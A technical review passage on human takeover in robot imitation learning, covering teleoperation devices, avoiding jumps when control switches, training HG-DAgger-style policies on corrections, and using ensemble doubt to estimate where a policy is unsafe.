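A tracking glove measures the operator's finger positions, which software converts into joint angles for a robot hand, a step called retargeting. An exoskeleton is a jointed frame worn on the arm or hand that measures movement directly. Because gloves and exoskeletons occupy the hands, operators often switch control with a pedal. Motors could keep an exoskeleton aligned with the robot between takeovers, but Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) warn in *RoboCopilot* that this may be unsafe because the policy would then move the operator's body.

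### The jump at the switch

Suppose a gripper is 40 centimetres from the left edge of a table when the operator takes over, and an absolute device points to 55 centimetres. The gripper lurches 15 centimetres to the right, although the operator hasn't moved.

If the device's position doesn't match the robot's when the operator takes over, the robot can lurch, and HG-DAgger records the lurch as the expert's action. If the operator usually rests the device to the right of the robot's position, many takeovers will begin with the same false movement, and the novice may learn it. If the mismatch varies between takeovers, it adds noise to the first actions of each correction, which are often the most urgent.

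*HACTS* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a driver grabbing a steering wheel that is out of line with the car's front wheels. With a robot hand, the problem can ruin the task at once. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, an absolute command makes the robot open its hand and drop the drill.

The robot can also jump when the operator gives control back. If the policy predicts absolute poses, its first command may pull the robot towards a position that was common in its training data. In an example from *RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the target position of a humanoid robot's right hand moved 8.3 centimetres along one axis between the operator's last command and the policy's first.

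A team can check for both problems by logging the commands just before and after each switch. If the commands differ greatly while the operator is holding still, the difference comes from the equipment rather than the correction.

### Starting from the robot's pose

The simplest remedy is to make every command relative to the moment of takeover. If r₀ and h₀ are the positions of the robot and the operator's hand at that moment, and h is the hand's current position, then the software sends

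command = r₀ + (h − h₀)

At the start h equals h₀, so the command equals the robot's current position and the robot doesn't jump. In the table example, an operator who moves the device from 55 to 58 centimetres moves the gripper from 40 to 43. Rotations work the same way, except that they are composed instead of added.

Song and colleagues apply this rule separately to the humanoid's base, torso, head and two hands. The operator only needs to roughly match the robot's posture before starting, and the software leaves this preparation out of the training data. Their policy also predicts changes from the last command instead of absolute poses, which makes the return of control smoother. They illustrate the difference with recorded examples, so it is unclear how often large jumps would occur with absolute poses.

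The drawback of relative commands is that the initial mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's never goes away. An operator whose wrist is already twisted may be unable to turn it as far as the robot needs. Li, Cui and Sadigh observed that people found rotation with a VR controller unintuitive because they kept having to reset the starting pose. The problem is worse for fingers. If the robot's finger has to bend another 50 degrees to close around an object, but the operator's can bend only another 30, the robot can't complete the grasp.

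Aligning the hand first reduces the mismatch. In *EgoWild2Dex* (2026), the software compares the operator's pose with the robot's and allows the switch only when the arm and hand are both within fixed tolerances. The robot must hold still during alignment, which is acceptable for an arm above a table. But aligning adds to the reaction delay, so this method suits only robots that can safely pause.

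### A leader arm that follows the robot

Motors in a leader arm can move it to match the robot's pose while the policy is in control, so the two are already aligned when the operator takes hold.

Wu and colleagues built such a device for a robot with two arms. At each joint, a motor pulls the leader towards the robot's angle like a spring:

torque on the leader = α · K · (θ_robot − θ_leader) + damping

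K is the stiffness of the spring, α scales how strongly the operator feels it, and the damping term resists differences in speed. While the policy drives, the spring is stiff, which keeps the device close to the robot. The operator can take over at any moment by engaging with the device. During a takeover, the software weakens the spring so the operator can move freely but still feels a scaled-down version of the forces on the robot.

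Xu and colleagues use a simpler version that synchronizes only positions and needs no force measurements from the robot. The operator switches control with a foot pedal. The parts for one arm cost $247, including $220 for seven small motors.

A leader arm that copies joint angles works only with robots of the same proportions. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) avoid this restriction in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*. Their leader matches the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, and software calculates the joint angles each arm needs. The parts cost about $1,000. The motors give force feedback for position only, because adding it for rotation would have made the device heavier.

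### Blending the commands

If a mismatch remains, the software can remove it gradually. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* describes a two-second blend from the robot hand's last command to the operator's live command. For a finger joint at 40 degrees and an operator's finger at 60, the command is 45 degrees after half a second and 50 after one.

Blending protects the robot, but someone still has to decide which commands to record. If the data contain the blended commands, the novice learns a slow drift towards the operator's pose that has nothing to do with the task. The system above instead records the operator's live command throughout, which in this example is 60 degrees from the first step onward. The data therefore still contain the original mismatch unless the operator aligned with the robot beforehand. The interface shows both poses side by side to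 help the operator do this.

Song and colleagues reject this kind of blending because it adds alignment movements to the data. *ROVE* (2026), also about a humanoid, reports that a seamless switch is hard to achieve in practice, even with a filter that smooths the commands. Its software removes the pause before the takeover and labels the operator's initial adaptation separately from the recovery. The software in *Learning from Fleet Experience* discards action chunks that begin in the first moments of a takeover, when operators may hesitate or adjust abruptly.

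A system can also blend the operator's commands with the policy's throughout the correction, as BlenDAgger does. The operator then lacks sole control, but their movements always have some effect, unlike under DAgger's random switching between operator and policy. Whether people still exaggerate their corrections probably depends on how strongly the policy counteracts them.

### One policy corrected with three devices

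Yan and colleagues made the most useful comparison of takeover devices for HG-DAgger. They trained a base policy on 25 demonstrations for each of two real tasks and ran it for the same number of rollouts with each of three devices: a keyboard, a VR controller and their motorized leader arm. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the base policy on the 25 corrections from each device. As a baseline, they also trained a policy from scratch on 50 full demonstrations.

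In the first task, the robot had to sort three coloured cubes into matching containers placed at random in a 45 by 35 centimetre area. In the second, it had to pick up a disk and lower it onto a pole, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The disk's hole was 15.6 millimetres wide and the pole 13.6, which left a gap of 1 millimetre on each side. The table shows success in 50 test rollouts and the total time spent collecting the additional data.

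| Additional data | Cube sorting: success | Cube sorting: time | Disk on pole: success | Disk on pole: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | None | 54% | None |
| 25 full demonstrations | 40% | 1,233 s | 60% | 474 s |
| 25 keyboard corrections | 48% | 335 s | 66% | 261 s |
| 25 VR corrections | 62% | 267 s | 74% | 333 s |
| 25 leader-arm corrections | 64% | 253 s | 86% | 227 s |

Corrections from any device gave better results than additional full demonstrations and took less time to collect. A correction with the leader arm took about 10 seconds on average.

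VR and the leader arm worked about equally well for cube sorting, at 62% and 64%, a difference of one rollout. The leader arm did better in the more precise task. The robot picked up the disk 90% of the time with either device's corrections, but it completed the insertion 78% of the time with VR corrections and 92% with leader corrections. The keyboard's weakness was grasping, where its corrections raised success only from 70% to 72%.

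The overall gap between the leader and VR on this task is six rollouts out of 50, which could be chance. The ten-rollout gap between the leader and the keyboard is more convincing. Each result also depends on a single set of 25 corrections, and Yan and colleagues don't report how many people supplied them. They used the keyboard to represent all devices that command velocity, including the 3D mouse. The keyboard is a poor stand-in for the 3D mouse, which can move the gripper in several directions at once.

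#### Scaling the movement

The leader arm can also magnify or reduce the operator's movements. The position of the robot's gripper is

x_robot = α(x_leader − c_leader) + c_task

where the two c terms are the centres of the leader's workspace and of the task area, and α is the scaling factor. Yan and colleagues use 2.0 for coarse work, such as carrying an object across the table, and 0.5 for fine work. If the operator's hand slips by 2 millimetres, the gripper moves 4 millimetres at the coarse setting and 1 millimetre at the fine one.

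They compared the two settings during the disk task. At 2.0, the operator arrived sooner but overshot and swung back and forth. While the operator was lining up the disk, its root-mean-square distance from the target (an average that gives large deviations more weight) was 6.5 millimetres sideways and 4.3 forwards, compared with 2.4 millimetres in both directions at 0.5.

At the default scale, the operator completed the insertion only about 40% of the time. Precision matters more for corrections than for demonstrations. In ordinary data collection, the operator can discard a failed attempt and start again. During a rollout, the situation the policy got into may be impossible to recreate, so the correction should work the first time.

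A small factor reduces reach. At a factor of 0.5, a leader arm with a range of 30 centimetres covers only 15 on the robot's side. Yan and colleagues keep the factor fixed during use, since changing it continuously would break the alignment between the two arms. Software can also scale a VR controller's movements, but they don't report the scale they used for their controller, so some of the leader's advantage on the disk task may come from scaling rather than from the motors.

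### Taking over a robot hand

The hardest case is the robot in *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has two arms, two hands and 56 degrees of freedom in total. The operator wears tracking gloves, each with a VR controller on the back, and takes over with foot pedals.

The fingers use relative retargeting, except when pinching. When the hand is open, the robot's fingertips copy how far the operator's have moved since the takeover. As the operator's thumb and finger approach each other, the software prioritizes bringing the robot's thumb and finger together, so the robot can complete a pinch even if the two hands started in different positions. Further terms prevent collisions between fingers and limit sudden movements.

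The arms have two modes. In full takeover, the operator's commands dominate. In copilot mode, the policy keeps controlling the arms and the operator's wrist movements add a temporary correction, which fades to zero when the wrist is still.

#### Less jitter and fewer failed grasps

Li, Huang and colleagues report that their method reduces jitter, the change in the hand's joint commands at the instant of the switch, by 99.8% compared with direct takeover. Two operators took over while the robot was holding a bread clip or a drill, with 30 takeovers for each combination of task and method. The 99.8% figure is for the bread clip, where average jitter fell from 0.0438 to 0.000068. With the drill, it fell by 99.0%. Direct takeover often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, while the new method almost always kept the grasp stable.

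Simple relative commands already removed most of the jump. On the bread clip, adding the change in the operator's finger position to the robot's last command reduced the jump by 86%.

The figure of 87.5% fewer grasp failures comes from a separate test, in which the operators had control from the start and picked up small parts. Over ten trials per method, they retried a grasp eight times with absolute retargeting and once with the new method. The average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. Simple relative commands led to nine retries, so the special treatment of pinches probably matters more here than relative mapping. These are small numbers from two people, and absolute retargeting did better when the task was to press the drill's trigger, with success in all ten trials compared with eight out of ten for the new method.

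Li, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a VLA policy on one hour of data from each mode. On three long tasks, corrections outperformed an hour of new demonstrations by 19% on average, and copilot mode generally did best. They suggest that copilot data stay closer to what the policy does by itself. But they didn't train a policy on takeovers that contained jumps, so their results don't show how much a jump in the data harms the novice.

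#### A cheaper set-up

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen et al., 2026) tracks the arm with simpler equipment. The operator holds a cube printed with visual markers, and a single camera works out its position and orientation. A motion-capture glove measures the fingers, and a neural network converts the measurements into commands for the robot's hand. Pressing a key starts the takeover and stores the poses of the cube and the gripper. The gripper then copies the cube's movement relative to these starting poses. The paper describes this relative mapping only for the arm, so a difference between the operator's fingers and the robot's could still cause a jump.

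### Comfort, data quality and the trained policy

Most studies of takeover devices measure only comfort and speed. A comfortable device may still produce poor data, and even data that look good may not train the best policy.

#### What operators prefer

In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people control a robot arm with a VR controller and a 3D mouse. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the VR controller averaged 79.1 and the 3D mouse 40.5. Participants also rated VR as less work, and 92% preferred it. Success rates did not differ significantly in two slow tasks, but VR was clearly better in tasks that required one quick, continuous movement. Participants flipped an object in a pan in 31% of attempts with VR and never with the 3D mouse.

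Everyone used VR before the 3D mouse, so the order may have affected the results. Fatigue would have worsened the 3D mouse's results, but participants had already practised every task, which should have improved them. The usability gap is large enough that the order is unlikely to explain all of it.

Yet VR isn't always easier. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, Aoki and Itadera (2026) had 23 people push buttons and turn knobs with both devices, in varying order. Participants pushed more buttons with VR but turned more knobs with the 3D mouse, which they also found less tiring for that task. Turning a knob halfway requires a large or repeated twist of the wrist with VR, but only steady pressure on a 3D mouse. Li, Cui and Sadigh found no significant difference between the devices in their study of 12 people, most of whom found VR mentally demanding and frustrating.

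Operators are mostly faster with devices that follow the hand. The eight students in Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues' study took an average of 151 seconds to sort objects with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse, 90 with a phone and 79 with VR. *TeleDex* (2026) also found a phone faster than a 3D mouse or keyboard. For a robot with a mobile base, participants in *Pixel* (2026) ranked VR controllers with joysticks above a leader arm.

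All these studies test full teleoperation, in which the operator performs the whole task from the beginning. A correction starts mid-task, often with the robot in an awkward position, and may last only a few seconds. Physical fatigue probably matters less over such short periods, while switching control quickly and predictably matters more. Although none of these studies tested it, a 3D mouse could do better for corrections than its usability score suggests, because the operator never has to align it with the robot.

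#### What the data look like

Zhou and colleagues conclude that VR gives higher-quality demonstrations, but they recorded no trajectories, so they measured only how well people performed the tasks.

Li, Cui and Sadigh compared VR and the 3D mouse with hand guiding, in which a person moves the robot itself. For each recorded state, they found the most similar states in the data set and calculated how much the actions differed. Large differences make the data harder to imitate. Hand guiding gave more consistent actions when opening a drawer and turning over a glass, while VR and the 3D mouse covered a wider range of states. When the robot had to press down hard on a bottle of hand sanitizer, hand guiding gave jerky data. The recorded positions don't include the person's push, and the researchers had to replay the movement on the robot to work out the commands. Needing this replay also makes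 hand guiding awkward for takeovers during a rollout.

#### What the policy learns

The trained policies in that study followed the same pattern. Hand guiding gave the best results on the drawer and the glass but did worse on the sanitizer. One person supplied all the training data, with 100 demonstrations per device and task, so the ranking may partly reflect that person's skills. A mixture of hand guiding and VR did better still on the glass, with 75% success compared with 70% for hand guiding alone, but this is a difference of one run out of 20.

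This evidence also comes from full demonstrations. Other studies train policies on corrections but don't compare devices. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested three tasks in situations where the initial policy had failed. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations and 50 leader-arm corrections averaged 67% success, compared with 47% for one trained on 100 demonstrations. This supports collecting corrections, but a 3D mouse might have produced the same gain. Yan and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that varies the device, collects corrections and tests the resulting policies.

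### Matching the device to the task

For a gripper that moves objects around a table, a VR controller with relative commands is a good default. It did about as well as the leader arm in cube sorting and works with any robot. A motorized leader arm is worth building if the task requires millimetre precision or the operator needs to feel contact. A 3D mouse suits slow adjustments and long rotations. A glove is justified only for tasks that need separate finger movements.

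The table's entries on precision come mostly from full teleoperation. The dollar amounts are for parts and exclude the robot.

| Device | Task precision | Degrees of freedom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Coarse corrections, one direction at a time | 6, plus gripper, but not smoothly combined | Almost nothing |
| 3D mouse | Slow adjustments and sustained rotation | 6 at once, plus a gripper button | Low |
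| VR controller | Reaching, placing and quick movements | 6 at once for each hand, plus gripper | Moderate |
| Motorized leader arm | Insertion to within millimetres, especially with scaled-down movement | All the arm's joints, or 6 at the gripper | About $250 to $1,000 per arm |
| Tracking glove with an arm tracker | Pinches, tool use and other finger movements | About 20 per hand, plus 6 for each wrist | Usually the highest |

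## Recording takeovers and training on them

HG-DAgger trains only on takeovers, but it is safer to save everything and select later, because nobody can repeat a rollout exactly. A useful log contains the observation, the executed action and who had control at each step, plus the action the policy would have taken during takeovers. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a version that stores whole successful trajectories and marks each frame as human or robot.

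### Which steps to keep

Kelly and colleagues train on every takeover step. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Meituan on a VLA policy for tabletop work, uses only takeovers from successful episodes. This excludes corrections that didn't help, but it also discards good ones if the robot later fails for an unrelated reason. *ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model corrects the robot instead of a human, also keeps the successful parts of failed episodes. This requires judging each part separately, not just the final outcome.

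Meituan's software also removes long stretches in which the arm doesn't move and the commands don't change. It uses different thresholds for each task to avoid removing slow, deliberate movements.

### Cutting takeovers into windows

If a policy picks one action at a time, each takeover step is a training example. A policy that predicts action chunks needs longer examples, called windows, which pair one observation with the next H actions. If all H actions have to come from the human, a takeover of L steps gives L − H + 1 windows, or none if L is smaller than H.

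Meituan uses 50-step windows and doesn't let them cross the boundary of a takeover. A 120-step takeover therefore gives 71 windows and a 45-step takeover gives none. At the system's control rate of 30 commands per second, 50 steps last 1.7 seconds, so any shorter correction is lost.

The rule favours long takeovers. Five takeovers of 120 steps give 355 windows, while ten of 60 steps give only 110 for the same amount of human control. It also underuses the end of each takeover. In the 120-step example, the last 49 observations never start a window, so the policy doesn't learn from that takeover how to act in the states where it will get control back.

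There are several ways to use the incomplete windows. The table shows how many windows begin during each takeover, assuming the recording continues for at least 49 steps afterwards.

| Treatment of incomplete windows | 120-step takeover | 45-step takeover | Labels after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 71 | 0 | None |
| Ignore the steps after release | 120 | 45 | None |
| Continue past release | 120 | 45 | What the policy did |
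| Fill in the missing labels | Up to 120 | Up to 45 | What later policies would do |

Cai and colleagues let their 50-step windows continue past the point where the human releases control. They had seen that a policy could undo a correction as soon as it regained control, and the policy learns from these windows how to carry on from the corrected position. If a recording ends too early, they keep windows with at least 15 valid steps and leave the rest out of the training loss. They keep only continuations that worked, because the policy could otherwise learn to imitate its own mistakes after the release.

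Li and colleagues, in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, tested the other two alternatives to discarding. Their policies used 16-step windows, and a simulated teacher kept control for 32 steps per takeover. Each takeover therefore gave 17 complete windows and 15 that began under the teacher's control but ran past the release.

The simpler method keeps the human actions at the start of an incomplete window and masks the rest, so the loss ignores them. On five simulated tasks, this did at least as well as discarding incomplete windows. The largest gain was in pushing a T-shaped block into place, where success rose from 57.9% to 71.0% when each method collected its own data. Data from a real tomato-picking robot included 4,591 partly human windows and 5,700 complete ones, so discarding the incomplete windows would have wasted a lot of data.

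The more ambitious method fills the gaps with the relabeling described earlier. Suppose the first 6 of 16 actions came from the human. The latest policy predicts the other 10, and the software accepts them up to the first step where later versions of the policy predict different actions. If that happens at step 12, steps 7 to 11 get new labels and the loss excludes steps 12 to 16.

Each new label is the centre of a range whose radius is the distance to the robot's original action, while human actions get a much narrower range. This raised success on the block task to 79.8%, so masking alone gave more than half of the total gain. In a separate test on the Square task, success fell from 96.3% to 59.4% when the policy had to match the new labels almost exactly.

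Masking is a good default because it uses every human action and doesn't require guessing labels. Relabeling is worth trying once there are many versions of the policy to compare.

### Balancing corrections and ordinary steps

Corrections are usually a small part of the data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 windows from demonstrations and 500 from takeovers. If training samples all windows with equal probability, a batch of 128 contains about six corrections. The network can then reduce its average error mostly by fitting the demonstrations, even if it handles the corrected situations badly.

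Drawing half of each batch from the corrections solves that problem, but the network might memorize them, including their accidental details. Over 30,000 batches, it would train on each correction about 3,800 times.

In 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues proposed an early solution for robot arms, called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). Unlike HG-DAgger, it also trains on the steps where the robot acted by itself. The policy learns from observations and actions drawn from

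q(s, a) ∝ α · ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a)

where ρ_I represents the human's steps during takeovers, ρ_R the robot's own steps, and α the extra weight on the human's. Mandlekar and colleagues set α to the number of robot steps divided by the number of human steps. With 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human steps, α is 9, and the two groups have equal influence. In practice, the software draws equally many examples from each.

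The paper gives a reason for training on both the human takeovers and the robot's own steps. People tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, so the timing of takeovers shows which actions should get extra weight. The robot's own steps keep the new policy close to the old one. Without them, the policy might start to fail in places where nobody has corrected it.

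IWR was tested on two simulated tasks, with one operator for threading a rod through a ring and three for the coffee machine. The table shows the average success rate after three rounds of corrections, using the best checkpoint from each training run.

| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
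| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR without balancing | 74.7% | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

IWR's advantage came mainly from how it used the data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to the data collected with HG-DAgger, it reached 87.3% and 85.6%. The benefit of balancing was less consistent. In threading, it added 7 to 10 points on data sets collected with the other methods, but only about 1 point on data collected with IWR.

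Li and colleagues found that imitating the robot's own steps can hurt performance. Their version of IWR did worse than training on corrections alone in all five online tests. On Square, for example, it succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for corrections alone. Their simulated teacher may explain part of the difference. It intervened only when the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, and it checked less often as training went on. Many poor actions therefore went uncorrected, and the policy learned to repeat them. Treating the robot's uninterrupted actions as approved is contested, and it makes sense only if the expert is strict.

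Meituan's HG-DAgger training leaves out the robot's own steps and weights every window from demonstrations and corrections equally. Each task had 200 to 500 demonstrations and 200 to 450 episodes with corrections. Equal weighting is a reasonable place to start when corrections are this common. If they make up only a few percent of the windows, a team should raise their share and check whether success improves.

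### Retraining or fine-tuning

As in the original HG-DAgger, Meituan trains each new policy on all the data collected so far. It starts every round from the same general-purpose checkpoint instead of the previous round's policy. This takes more computing time, but bad behaviors from earlier policies can't carry over to the new one.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) shows how well simple pooling can work. The study used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. An operator took over by pressing the trigger on a VR controller and returned control by releasing it. The software also saved the last few observations before each takeover, so that the recording included what led up to the problem.

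They began with 20 full demonstrations of each of three real tasks, then collected 20 takeovers, retrained on all the data and collected 20 more takeovers. For comparison, they trained policies on 40 and 60 full demonstrations. The table gives the average amount of rice scooped in 45 seconds and the scores on the other two tasks, first with a camera on the gripper and then with one that viewed the whole scene.

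| Training data | Rice | Pen in box | Folding trousers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 4.0 g | 30% / 40% | 30% / 30% |
| 40 demonstrations | 19.8 g | 60% / 40% | 57.5% / 45% |
| 20 demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 35.4 g | 100% / 90% | 70% / 70% |
| 60 demonstrations | 41.0 g | 60% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| 20 demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 49.2 g | 90% / 100% | 82.5% / 80% |

Takeovers did better than the same number of extra demonstrations in all ten comparisons. They were also shorter. For rice, the 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers lasted 466 seconds, compared with 869 for 60 demonstrations, not counting the time the operator spent watching. Each result comes from only ten trials, so some of the smaller differences, such as 49.2 against 41.0 grams of rice, could be due to chance. Moletta and colleagues also didn't test takeovers without the saved observations, so it is unclear how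 much the observations helped.

If frequent retraining is impractical, a team can collect more corrections before each round. Mandlekar and colleagues compared their three rounds with one large round that had the same number of human steps. The single round did about as well on the threading task but about 7 points worse on the coffee machine task, which has more places to fail.

Fine-tuning the previous policy is faster, but the training data should still include the old demonstrations. A third option is to leave the large policy unchanged and train a small network that adds a correction to its actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a system that updates such a network after each takeover, while the operator keeps working. A quarter of every batch comes from the latest takeover, so the operator soon sees its effect. With the same two hours of takeovers,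 this method reached 53.3% success at inserting plugs, while retraining the whole policy with HG-DAgger reached 20.0%.

The correction network must not receive the large policy's action as an input. Its training label is the human's action minus the policy's, so a network given the policy's action can most easily fit the second term by copying that input with the sign reversed. This cancels the large policy's action, and the small network then has to learn the whole action from a few takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a flexible pad, the success rate was 57.5% without a correction network, 95.0% with one that did not receive the policy's action, and 40.0% with one that did.

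### Copying the operator's pace

A policy can copy how slowly an operator makes fine adjustments. The system that trains a correction network avoids this with pace-aligned labels, which it calculates as follows.

Let sᵢ be the robot's position at step i of the takeover and aᵢ the position that the policy would have commanded. The length of the policy's intended step is

φᵢ = ‖aᵢ − sᵢ‖

After the takeover ends, the software follows the operator's path forward from sᵢ for a distance of φᵢ. The point it reaches, pᵢ, becomes the new target, and the correction network learns the difference pᵢ − aᵢ. If less than φᵢ of the path remains, the target is the end of the path.

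Suppose an operator guides a plug towards a socket at 2 millimetres per step, while the policy would have moved it 7 millimetres in one step in a slightly wrong direction. The target is the point 7 millimetres along the operator's path, halfway between the positions the operator reached after three and four steps, so the policy learns the operator's direction but keeps its own step length.

In the pad-placing task, training on pace-aligned labels gave a 95.0% success rate, compared with 77.5% for the operator's raw actions. The average overlap between the pad and its target area, as a share of the total area they covered, was 80.4% with aligned labels and 47.3% with raw actions. The aligned labels therefore improved placement accuracy more than success rate, but the evidence comes from only one simulated task.

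The method gives every step of a takeover the operator's final gripper command, so if the operator closes the gripper halfway through, the policy is trained to close it from the start. The method would also be wrong for a car whose driver brakes before an obstacle, because there the lower speed is the correction.

### Pauses and the execution horizon

Pauses cause a problem that more corrections may not fix. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, published in August 2026, examines the execution horizon, the number of actions a policy carries out from each chunk before it plans again. A short horizon lets the robot react sooner, but policies trained on human demonstrations often do best with a medium one. A common explanation is that planning less often reduces compounding error. If so, HG-DAgger should help most at short horizons.

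The researchers tested this on a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations from one of two scripted experts. The first expert decided what to do based on the two most recent moments, which the policy could also see. The second added human habits, such as pausing for up to 16 steps or lining up the leg several times.

They then ran HG-DAgger separately for each expert at execution horizons of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions. In each of three rounds, they collected 50 failures per horizon, a person marked where each failure began, and the scripted expert supplied 40 corrections. The person had to mark 1,500 failures in total.

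The best horizon became slightly shorter with the first expert and did not change noticeably with the second. HG-DAgger mostly fixed basic errors, such as missed insertions. Policies trained on the second expert still idled or repeatedly lined up the leg.

Suppose an expert always waits ten steps before inserting a part, and the policy sees only the current image, which stays the same throughout the wait. In the data, the expert moves on from that image one time in ten. A policy that moves on with the same probability at each step will still be waiting after 30 steps about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). In practice it may wait much longer, since diffusion policies that repeat a movement once tend to keep repeating it. If the policy instead plans a sequence of actions just before the pause and carries out more than ten of them, the pause ends on time.

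HG-DAgger doesn't solve this because the corrections contain the same pauses. A longer history helps. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, increasing the history from 2 frames to 8 improved success and reduced the best horizon from 8 actions to 2. But long histories can require more data. On the table task, policies with long histories and very short horizons still did poorly with 200 demonstrations from the second expert, but did best with 1,000.

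### Signs of trouble after retraining

Some failures point to a problem with the data or the training method rather than to a lack of corrections.

A hesitating robot stops, creeps forward or repeats an alignment without finishing it. The policy has probably copied pauses or slow movement from its training data. A quick test is to run the same policy with a longer execution horizon. If the robot no longer gets stuck, copied pauses are probably the cause, and the team should trim them or give the policy a longer history. If it moves steadily but too slowly, pace-aligned labels are a better fix. A correction network that receives the large policy's action as input can also make the robot hover over its target with small back-and-forth movements.

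A policy trained on takeovers can make **needless recovery motions**, such as backing away or lifting the gripper when nothing is wrong. Most takeovers begin after a mistake, so the policy may learn to start recovering in situations that only resemble those mistakes. In tests of PHIL, the system that previews the robot's path, earlier takeovers greatly reduced these motions. Giving corrections less weight or adding complete demonstrations may also help.

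**Forgetting** means that the robot fails at something it could do before. This can happen if the team fine-tunes only on new corrections or gives them too much weight, because training then includes too little of what already worked. The team can detect it by testing every new policy from a saved set of starting positions where the old policy succeeded. The usual remedy is to include the original demonstrations in each batch. A correction network needs a separate safeguard because it could change actions that were already good. The system above penalizes large corrections, which pushes them towards zero wherever the operator has never taken over.

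## Using takeovers to estimate where the policy is unsafe

When the expert takes over, they correct the novice and also show that they don't trust it in the current state. HG-DAgger uses these judgments to learn a threshold on the novice's doubt, called τ, in addition to training the novice. Kelly and colleagues wanted to use τ to predict where the trained policy will drive badly when no expert is there to judge.

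### Calculating doubt and τ

The novice in HG-DAgger is an ensemble of neural networks. Where the training data determine the right action, the networks mostly agree. In unfamiliar states, each network extrapolates in its own way and their outputs spread out. Let C be the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs for an observation o. Its diagonal contains the variance of each output, and doubt is the length of that diagonal:

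d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

Suppose four networks output steering angles of 1, 1, 3 and 3 degrees and speeds of 4, 4, 5 and 5 metres per second. The variances are 1 for steering and 0.25 for speed, so doubt is √(1² + 0.25²), or 1.03. If steering were measured in radians, doubt would be 0.25, almost all of it from speed. The outputs therefore need comparable scales, or doubt will mostly reflect the one with the larger numerical variance.

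After training, Kelly and colleagues set τ to the mean of the last quarter of the doubt values logged at takeovers. They use only the last quarter because those takeovers corrected novices similar to the finished one. A smaller share would be even more relevant but would leave fewer values to average.

Suppose the log contains eight values, in this order:

0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.34, 0.26

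The last quarter is 0.34 and 0.26, so τ is 0.30. The formula printed in the HG-DAgger paper gives 0.50 because its sum starts at the sixth value, so it adds three numbers but divides by two. This appears to be a mistake, and the definition in the text is the one to follow. With 400 takeovers, the extra term would change τ by only about 1%.

The estimated permitted set contains every state in which doubt is at most τ. It approximates the true permitted set, which only the expert knows. The approximation isn't cautious, because τ is an average and some of the takeovers used to compute it happened at lower doubt. In the example, the estimated set includes a state where the expert took over at a doubt of 0.26. A team that wants a safety margin could use a low percentile of the recent doubt values instead of their mean.

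### Starting inside and outside the estimated set

To test τ, Kelly and colleagues started a trained novice in simulation from states inside and outside the estimated permitted set. They limited both groups to speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second and headings within 15 degrees of straight ahead, and restricted the car's position and its distance from the parked cars. They set these limits to avoid comparing ordinary driving with extremely dangerous situations.

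| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent outside the set as inside it, and departures were 20 times as frequent. The paper doesn't give the number of collisions or departures. The two rates inside the set are identical, so there may have been as few as one of each in 1.65 kilometres. Even then, the upper 95% limit for each rate would be about 2.9 per kilometre, well below the rates outside the set.

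The gap is probably real, but checking whether the car was on the road might also have separated good starts from bad ones fairly well. The starting positions spanned 12 metres, 6 on either side of the median, and the road is only 6 metres wide, so about half the range was off the road. The training data contain few examples there, and the novice is already in an unsafe position. Kelly and colleagues didn't compare doubt with a simple rule like this, so the test shows that doubt carries information about risk but not that an ensemble is needed to get that information.

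### The risk maps

The second test used a novice trained on the real car. Kelly and colleagues divided the area around the car into small cells, calculated the novice's doubt along curved paths through the area and interpolated between the paths. They marked a cell as safe if the novice's doubt there was at most τ, and compared the result with a map of free and occupied space, where occupied space was anything off the road or inside a parked car.

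The HG-DAgger paper shows maps of one layout for τ and two other thresholds. The τ map roughly matches the real obstacles. A moderately higher threshold marks dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marks too much of the open road as dangerous. The paper then repeats the comparison on 40 random layouts with a range of thresholds, and τ is close to the best choice on every accuracy measure it uses.

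This is good evidence that the expert's takeovers set a sensible threshold, since the software calculated τ without using the maps. It also shows that the result is sensitive to τ, so the error in the misprinted formula could matter. In the eight-value example, that formula makes τ two thirds too large.

Kelly and colleagues point out that free space can be unsafe. A car travelling at 4.5 metres per second needs about 1.4 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. A car heading for a parked car at that speed from one metre behind will therefore hit it, although the spot one metre behind is free. A threshold that matches the map of free space perfectly would classify that spot as safe.

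### When the networks agree and are wrong

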